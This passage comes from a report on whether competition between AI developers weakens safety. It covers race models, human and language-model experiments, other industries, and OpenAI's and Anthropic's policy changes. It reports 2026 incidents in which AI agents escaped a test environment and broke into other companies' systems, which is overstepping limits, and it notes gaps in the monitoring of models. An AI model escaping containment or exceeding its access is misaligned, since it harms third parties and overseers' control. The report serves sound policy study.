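Restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of Gan's three developers keeps to the rule's pace, the other two cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

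UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful finding by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn that competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. Gan also finds that one developer's restraint can slow its rivals, but the effect depends on the prize. When the prize is small compared with what a developer keeps even if it loses, a rival's restraint can prompt the others to speed up. A promise also has to be believable, and in Gan's model each developer would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge to keep to a common pace.

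Gan's most surprising result is that open source would slow all three developers to the pace of the common rule, without anyone ordering them to, if each published its findings about capability immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so going faster would no longer help a developer win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would have to consider all of the resulting hazard when deciding how fast to go.

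This condition is much stronger than releasing open-weight models, because a company can publish a finished model while keeping its latest research secret, and the delay before publication gives it a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the published findings without publishing their own. The hazard in Gan's model is that developers lose control of their AI, so the result doesn't cover criminals who might use the same findings. Still, the result gives some support to Buterin's case for spreading technology.

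### Which of the numbers are assumptions

Gan took the 18 months of racing, the 75 per cent risk and the three companies from a worked example by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on capability, then chose the importance of a head start to make them do so. The 69 months is the model's result given these inputs. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to attract AI companies for them to race this fast despite this much danger, but not that they are racing.

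Other inputs are assumptions too, including the size of the prize and how fast computing power grows. The estimate of how much safety research achieves was set by fitting the model to another of the forecasters' judgements, that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40 per cent. In the model, with only two developers, the period lengthens to 28 months and the risk falls to 53 per cent. With four, the period is under 15 months and the risk is 81 per cent.

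The conclusions depend most on the level of danger. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, and the prize explains an average of 44 per cent of the difference, less than the unpaid hazard does. Below a risk of about 12 per cent, Gan can't fit the model at all, because impatience and the unpaid hazard alone would push developers past the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe. Gan's figure is for a full-speed race, so the estimates aren't directly comparable, but somebody who shares the researchers' view should put less weight on the split between prize and hazard.

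### When rivals would slow down without being told

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep to it, but real developers can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can do this at any moment. Each can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety (research on controlling AI, and society's readiness for it) improves at a fixed rate g, a fraction of that maximum. The firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety allows.

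A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because it gains something from its rival's slower progress. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. These two amounts divide the possible levels of danger into three ranges:

- If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they would prefer racing even if they could decide together.
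- If the hazard is between the two amounts, slowing down together pays but slowing down alone doesn't. Both racing and restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down, because a leader gains by slowing even against a rival that never does.

When α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety improves at half the maximum speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it improves at nine-tenths of the maximum speed. With a constant hazard of 0.3, the firms would race in the first case and slow down in the second. Besides producing fixes, better safety research thus reduces what firms lose by waiting. More patient firms are also easier to restrain.

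In the middle range, firms face the version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the only problem is trust. Each firm paces itself as long as it sees the other doing so, and the threat of a renewed race discourages cheating. That threat weakens when firms keep their best models private. If safety improves at half the maximum speed, a firm that cheats unseen for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Pacing therefore survives in this range only if rivals discover cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators into companies to track unreleased models.

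In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops racing can't restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they find out too slowly, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other will race no matter what. Even when firms find out fairly quickly, each would rather stop second, so both may continue for a while past the point where they would like to stop together.

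These results need not conflict with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because they concern different information. Learning that a rival is close behind can start a race, while being able to see that a rival has slowed down makes it safer to slow down too. Developers might therefore do better to let inspectors confirm that they are keeping to an agreed pace, but not publish exactly how capable their models are. Whether that would be enough depends on how dangerous AI is, and Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate which of their three ranges of danger AI falls in.

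### How much does the winner take?

There is less reason to expect a race if coming second is nearly as good as coming first. Emery and colleagues found that less decisive races were safer, or at least no more dangerous, in most of the cases they examined. In Gan's model, halving the importance of a head start lengthens the period from 18 to 29 months and lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent.

Up to 2026, the race seems to have been less decisive than the one Armstrong and his co-authors imagined. OpenAI lost its early lead, and customers can switch to models only months behind the best. That could change if developers' own AI speeds up their research. RAND, an American research organisation, models when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. It warns that governments can overreact to temporary leads as well as miss lasting ones.

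But a false belief that the winner will take everything can start a race as easily as a true one, because developers act on what they expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges that belief. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country or company can't assume that its choice leaves theirs unchanged, as it could in the prisoner's dilemma. If its rival will copy its choice, a developer should be careful, because the payoff is 3 for mutual care and 2 for mutual racing. This argument works only if the rival can see what the developer is doing.

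### Does going slower make AI safer?

In all four models, developers have to give up speed to get safety. In Gan's model, this tradeoff depends on safety knowledge growing while capability development is delayed. If nobody learned anything during the delay, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to risky AI models, so racing developers would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

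Some safety work may need the newest AI systems, because researchers can't study a dangerous ability that no system has yet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan's general model allows stronger AI systems to change the productivity of safety research, but Gan holds that productivity constant in the published numbers. If safety researchers learn mostly from each new generation of AI systems, a long pause would achieve less than these models predict, and a slow advance might do better than a halt.

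More safety work doesn't necessarily slow the race either. When Gan makes all three developers spend 25 per cent of their computing on safety instead of 5, they respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk falls to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also set the pace. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

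Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. If being first brings a large advantage, they release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm can hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes, and then fewer firms may enter the market than would be best for the industry. Holding back to learn seems more likely when others can observe a new product's failures than when a failure would be a catastrophe that leaves nobody time to learn.

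### Who suffers from a catastrophe?

All four models assume that one developer's catastrophe harms the others too, but economists disagree about whether this discourages racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on how soon competitors release their AI, because it enters each competitor's calculations in the same way and cancels out. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk stops the race. The results differ because they depend on whether a developer can reduce the danger by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader can, because the danger depends on the most advanced AI in existence. A developer can't if it expects somebody else to have an equally dangerous AI next month.

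If a disaster hurt only the company that caused it, that company would bear all the harm, but the developers in Gan's model would have just as much reason to hurry, because each already counts only the loss of its own business. The race slows when each developer also counts the harm it does to its rivals, but even then the prize keeps the risk at 33 per cent. Making companies pay for harm to others might help slow the race when they and their insurers would survive an accident, but it can't do much about a disaster that leaves nobody to sue or be sued.

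Emery and colleagues instead assume that the losing team's AI can also cause harm. In their model, the more the loser's precautions matter, the greater the total risk. Weak teams take fewer precautions, and each team is tempted to rely on the other's. This fits AI better than a model in which only the winner is dangerous, because every frontier developer already runs powerful systems.

These calculations mostly leave out the public's losses. Gan's common rule is the one that would be best for the three developers. It doesn't count the lives of people who own no part of the developers, which would be a reason to go even slower, or what customers would lose by waiting years longer for better AI.

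### Should one company build it alone?

Taken literally, these models strongly support monopoly. A single team in the 2013 model has no rivals, so it takes every precaution. Setting N to 1 in Gan's formula leaves impatience as the only reason to hurry, so a lone developer would choose the same 69 months as a common rule would set. Similarly, a merger of the two bus companies would stop the speeding as well as a timetable would, but that comparison leaves out the effect on fares.

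None of the four models includes the harm a monopolist might do with its power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a possible future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. We can add that danger to the 2013 model with a made-up number. Suppose whoever controls the only powerful AI has a 60 per cent chance of using it to dominate everyone else, and that this is as bad as a disaster. A single careful team then brings a 60 per cent chance of a terrible outcome.

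Starting with two racing teams gives a worse result if the winner still takes everything. The race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and the winner dominates in 60 per cent of the remaining cases, so the total chance of disaster or domination is 80 per cent.

If both teams end up with comparable AI and can hold each other back, the danger of domination might disappear. The total risk would then be at most 50 per cent, which is better than under monopoly. It would probably be lower, because a team that expects to keep its position even if it comes second has less reason to cut safety. Rivalry is therefore most useful as a check on power when leads don't last, which is also when racing should be mildest. The worst case is when a lead becomes permanent and competitors know in advance that it will.

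## Does competition lower safety in experiments and in other industries?

Race models calculate what a self-interested developer would do under pressure. Real people may be more careful or more reckless. Researchers have looked for evidence in games that volunteers play for small sums, and in industries with varying levels of competition and records of quality.

### Racing for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more, earning 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance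 of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race would finish with 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player could beat an always-Safe rival by choosing Unsafe just once, at a 10 per cent risk of a setback. With a 10 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each, slightly more than if both had always chosen Safe.

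Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a separate gambling task would show who took risks in the race, but neither prediction held.

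The paper's title overstates the evidence. The finding in it comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. For a player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe, that is a rise from 50 to 57 per cent. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and isn't significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. A simpler analysis, which averages over what both players had just done, found no clear effect of being ahead or behind.

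The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. In the simpler analysis, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of doing the same, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 per cent. This fits the models in which developers hold back as long as they see each other holding back. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer without one.

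### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The human figure was 56 per cent.

The effect of falling behind depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the researchers told it that it was running a company whose boss liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). This reversal may only be because players who choose Unsafe more often tend to end up in front. Another small model, GPT-5.4-nano, chose Unsafe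 about 85 per cent of the time in any position unless the researchers gave it such a personality. Across the models tested, changing the personality from the most cautious to the most daring raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

A model that chooses a valid move may not understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. These results are mostly evidence about how models respond to prompts. They would matter more if companies let AI agents make safety decisions, because the wording of the agents' instructions could then affect those decisions more than the agents' position in the race.

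In a laboratory game, researchers can fix the payoffs and see every choice, which they can't do with companies. If people copy an unsafe rival even for £2, the mechanism doesn't depend on unusually greedy executives. But we can't use the game to estimate how large the effect is among companies. A company has lawyers, regulators, a reputation and staff who may refuse to cut corners, but it also has far more to gain. The setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt everybody.

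### Hurried science

Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape usually deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores how well the structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the topic. They used facts available before each project began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often scientists would cite the structure. Then they compared proteins ranked near the top by predicted citations with proteins ranked near the bottom.

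The promising proteins were about 60 per cent more likely than the unpromising ones to attract a race between teams (roughly 10 per cent did, compared with 6 per cent). Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, but their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, the typical promising structure was worse than about three-quarters of the unpromising ones.

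The difficulty of working on promising proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. Allowing for the proteins' size and complexity shrank the gap by only about a tenth, and the same lead scientists did worse work on their promising projects than on their other ones. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to cover as many proteins as possible, and who publish papers on only about a fifth of them. In those groups, quality fell less as a protein's promise rose. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive planned to work faster and run fewer checks.

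Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a discovery in these races were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, though they got less attention. A fairly modest reward for being first therefore seems to be enough to make people hurry. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A developer can likewise repair a flawed chatbot later, but it can't undo a catastrophe caused by an AI system.

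### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price fixed by law. Most drivers want a pass, so garages can win customers by being lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests and found that failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, that is about one extra pass for every hundred cars that would have failed. Garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more competitors nearby.

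That effect is tiny, but New York's garages already had plenty of competition. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area and about half the areas have only one. Using 15 million inspections of older cars, they found that when a competitor arrived, the share of cars passing the whole inspection at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so these firms failed about half as many cars on emissions as before. The increase was largest where the newcomer ended a monopoly, and later arrivals added little, which would explain the New York result. Pass rates began to rise six months before the competitor opened, apparently because existing firms wanted a reputation for passing cars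 easily.

Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent in the areas that gained a competitor. Some of that increase may have other causes, since the government added firms mainly where the number of cars was growing. Traffic accidents did not change, even though firms had also become more lenient about safety faults. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice bad brakes during the inspection and later fix them or drive more carefully, even if the car passes. Drivers have much less reason to act on exhaust fumes, which mostly harm other people.

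One recommendation is to give each area to a single inspection firm chosen by competitive tender. Such a firm gains no customers by being lenient and could lose its concession if the government catches it. This arrangement relies heavily on the threat of government punishment, so the case for monopoly inspectors doesn't extend to companies that answer to nobody. Less rivalry doesn't always lead to more care, either. Three German carmakers agreed with each other to limit the size of the tanks for exhaust-cleaning fluid in their diesel cars, which saved boot space and let the cars pollute more.

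### Ratings paid for by the rated

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the rated company pays for them and wants a high one. For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. Then, between 1997 and 2007, a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth to about a third.

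Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. As Fitch's share rose, the two older rating agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became less informative. Where Fitch's share was small, companies rated "junk" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated safe, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was large. The agencies' reputations were worth protecting partly because they brought future profits, and a third competitor reduced those profits.

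The evidence on credit ratings is more disputed than the evidence on garages. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. For government ratings, the effect depended on which competitor was growing. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, the two big agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch grew but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, grew. Pressure from regulators also reduced the temptation to inflate ratings.

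### English hospitals under two sets of rules

England has tried competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s, local health authorities and some family doctors bought treatment for their patients and could bargain over the price. Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) found in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* that heart-attack patients were slightly more likely to die in hospitals that faced more competition.

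In 2006 the government introduced competition again, but this time it set the price of each treatment and let patients choose where to go for planned care. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many rivals nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the change. Where hospitals had more rivals, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

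A standard result in economics helps to explain the difference. A seller that sets both its price and its spending on quality will do best by spending this share of its revenue on quality:

share = (response of demand to quality) ÷ (response of demand to price)

Suppose that a hospital gets 0.4 per cent more patients if it spends 1 per cent more on improving care, and 2 per cent more if it cuts its price by 1 per cent. It then makes the most profit by spending 20 per cent of its revenue on improving care. If a rival opens nearby, the same price cut might bring 4 per cent more patients, because buyers can easily compare prices, while the same increase in spending on care brings only 0.5 per cent more, because they can hardly compare death rates. The most profitable share then falls to 12.5 per cent. If the government fixes the price, the hospital can't compete on price, so any increase in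 how strongly patient numbers respond to quality gives it a reason to spend more on care, provided that each extra patient brings in more than they cost.

In the 1990s buyers could see prices and waiting times but knew little about death rates. By the late 2000s patients and their doctors had more information about quality. Because the government changed prices, information and who chose the hospital around the same time, the two studies can't separate their effects. Critics also point out that people having a heart attack go where the ambulance takes them, so choice could have saved them only by improving how the whole hospital was run.

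### Can the buyer see safety, and does the buyer care?

Fixed prices can't be the whole explanation, because New York's emissions tests had fixed prices too. When sellers can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers want, which is survival for patients and a certificate for drivers.

| Setting | What those choosing could see | Who bore most of the harm | Large reward for being first? | Quality under more competition |
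|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Quality scores, after the work was done | Later researchers | Some | Worse |
| Emissions tests | Whether the car passed | People breathing the air | No | Worse |
| Credit ratings | The rating | Investors | No | Probably worse, but disputed |
| Hospitals, 1990s | Price and waiting times | Patients | No | Slightly worse |
| Hospitals after 2006 | More about quality, at a fixed price | Patients | No | Better |

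Visibility matters most, because buyers who would pay for safety can't reward it unless they can recognise it. The 1990s hospitals harmed their own patients, and competition still didn't help. But visibility is not enough if the harm falls on somebody else. A driver may know that the car pollutes too much and be grateful to the garage for overlooking it. Visibility also helps less when the reward goes to whoever finishes first. In the protein research, published scores did not stop teams from rushing.

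Customers can see some kinds of safety in frontier AI. A company that uses a model to write software will find out whether the code works, and a law firm will notice invented court cases. These faults hurt the customers themselves, who can switch to another developer, so competition should make models more reliable in everyday use. Customers can't easily see whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, or whether it behaves well only when it is being tested. They see even less of the unreleased models that developers use internally. Most of the harm from such failures would fall on outsiders, as with car exhaust.

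The reward for being first in AI is harder to judge, since OpenAI's early lead didn't last. But scientists rushed their work for a much smaller advantage than AI developers hope to gain.

Publishing independent safety tests would tell customers more about the risks, but if developers can choose and pay their own testers, the testers will have the same reason to be lenient as garages and rating agencies. Where a monopoly on inspections is politically impossible, Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning drivers to particular stations, and a regulator could assign testers to AI developers in the same way. Even honest test results won't do much to protect outsiders if customers are content to buy a riskier model because it is cheaper or more capable. Somebody would have to set a minimum safety standard for all developers.

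## What have AI developers done to safety under competition?

Governments have set few binding safety standards for frontier AI, so developers mostly write their own rules and decide how long to test their models. Their policies and their employees' accounts show that safety practices have weakened in some respects and strengthened in others since 2023. It is harder to tell how much competition contributed to these changes, because costs, investors, politics and new beliefs about risk could have led to some of the same decisions.

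### Days of testing where there had been months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to assess its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper cited eight people and reported that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who called the push reckless and thought the company should be getting more cautious.

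OpenAI replied that it was using automated tools and testing nearly finished versions of its models. A few days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. That is a sensible reason to spend less time on each model, since a small update doesn't need another six months, but it doesn't explain why people who knew the tools thought the testing had got worse.

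The timing fits the theory that competition was responsible. OpenAI began testing GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT showed how large the market was. Without rivals, OpenAI would probably still have automated its tests to save money, but would have had less reason to hold testers to a release date.

### Permission to do less if a rival does

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for models that could cause severe harm through biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level of ability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

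In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that adjusting them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

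OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unguarded model would raise the danger whatever OpenAI did. That is plausible for deliberate misuse, because one model's refusal to help with a weapon protects fewer people if criminals can get that help from another. The argument is much weaker for AI agents that act against their developer's wishes, because a company's badly controlled agents can still cause harm even if a rival's are badly controlled too.

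OpenAI would judge whether it had met these conditions. The last condition also ties OpenAI's minimum to the safeguards of the least careful developer. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 per cent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 55 per cent and still be more protective than the rival, though it would have to argue that the overall risk had barely changed.

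Competition plainly shaped this clause, which would be pointless without rivals. But the clause only permits weaker safeguards, and the developer must announce any change, so outsiders can notice it. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its policy in October 2024, so developers seem to be adopting similar exceptions as well as similar safeguards.

Another change in the same revision probably had less to do with rivals. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category that required testing under the framework. Fortune (2025) described this as making tests for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that it needed solutions across society.

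### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous AI capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

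The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide list alone. It gave a "collective action problem" as the reason, saying that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

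In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Politicians had also become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety. And some safeguards might be impossible for any single company to achieve, since RAND had described its highest security level for AI models as "currently not possible".

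A developer with no rivals would also have struggled with unclear tests and security levels it couldn't reach, but it could have waited for better tests and security and lost only time and revenue. Competition therefore seems to be a large part of why Anthropic dropped the pause instead of preparing to use it. Yet Anthropic weakened its promise in anticipation of a situation that it wrote had "not yet arisen", in which its pause would leave careless developers in the lead.

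Investors may also have mattered, because a company that has promised to stop under certain conditions is harder to finance. Anthropic was about to sign enormous contracts for computing power, and it sold shares to the public nine months later. Anthropic did not give investors as a reason, and nothing in the policy proves they were one.

People disagree about how much the old promise required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Commenters in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over whether earlier writing on such commitments meant that a company should pause even if nobody else did.

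Anthropic replaced the pause with three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two cover only "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the recent pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
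| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise resembles the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh found could sustain restraint, in which each firm holds back as long as it sees the other doing the same. But one careless competitor is enough to suspend the promise. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with one reckless developer, and in most of the race models, the danger is greatest in that situation. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors.

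The new policy is stronger in some ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances must let outside experts review it and publish their criticisms. These duties make Anthropic's actions easier to see, but they don't require it to stop.

### Warnings before the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Months earlier, two employees had warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no further security measures. The New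 York Times, which saw the messages, reported the exchange, and Business Standard reprinted the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman said the company took every safety concern seriously but needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, though OpenAI had the most. This could mean that all four companies were under the same pressure to hurry, or that nobody yet knows how to control such agents reliably.

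The emails are unusually direct evidence that a deadline took priority over a precaution. They do not show who was behind the deadline, which could have come from customers, investors or OpenAI's own plans as easily as from a rival. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) gives more evidence about the role of rivals. Five people said that staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

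But staff had begun complaining before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If OpenAI was already careless then, competition for ChatGPT's customers can't be the whole cause. A small research company that grew extremely fast may never have built good security.

OpenAI's next steps are hard to explain as pure racing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach had forced the company to pause training. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

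OpenAI had just seen what its agents could do, and in the race models, a developer slows down if it comes to believe the danger is high enough. It was also under intense public scrutiny, and other companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown too, which made a delay less damaging. The delay was also short, with OpenAI releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later.

Basu reports that Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". He evidently thought that public shareholders might make those decisions harder, which suggests that pressure from investors is a separate problem from competition with rivals. OpenAI was still trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

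### Do safety practices spread between rivals?

Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which one developer's safety practice pushes others to match it. It considers the policy a partial success. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a similar document in May 2024. Anthropic says some companies have also adopted filters like its own, which check questions and answers for help with biological weapons.

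Governments also pressed developers to publish safety policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish theirs. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind had published its framework only days earlier. Anthropic gave the other developers a model to copy, but they would probably have had to publish something anyway.

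By 2026, California and the European Union legally required large developers to document how they manage catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices met those requirements, and identified it as the document that California's law requires. According to GovAI, developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. Competition may therefore have done some good by giving legislators a tested example. Companies still choose most of what goes into the frameworks they must publish.

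In summer 2025 two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with harmful requests, but that its reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

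A monopolist could not have arranged this exercise, because it would have had no equally expert competitor to invite. The exercise was a mild form of the exposure that defenders of rivalry hope for. But both companies agreed to the tests in advance, and neither let the other examine its unreleased models, where the most serious problems would first appear.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within a day Altman had called this a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI might have offered such access anyway after the summer's incidents, and Altman said the company had been discussing its pace for weeks. But his quick reply and his promise of the same kind of access suggest that he was matching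 a competitor.

The promise is also easy to make before the evaluators start work. If the companies choose the evaluators, they may be as lenient as the garages that test car emissions. Giving evaluators the right to publish their findings would help, provided that a company can't quietly replace one who does.

### Holding back a model

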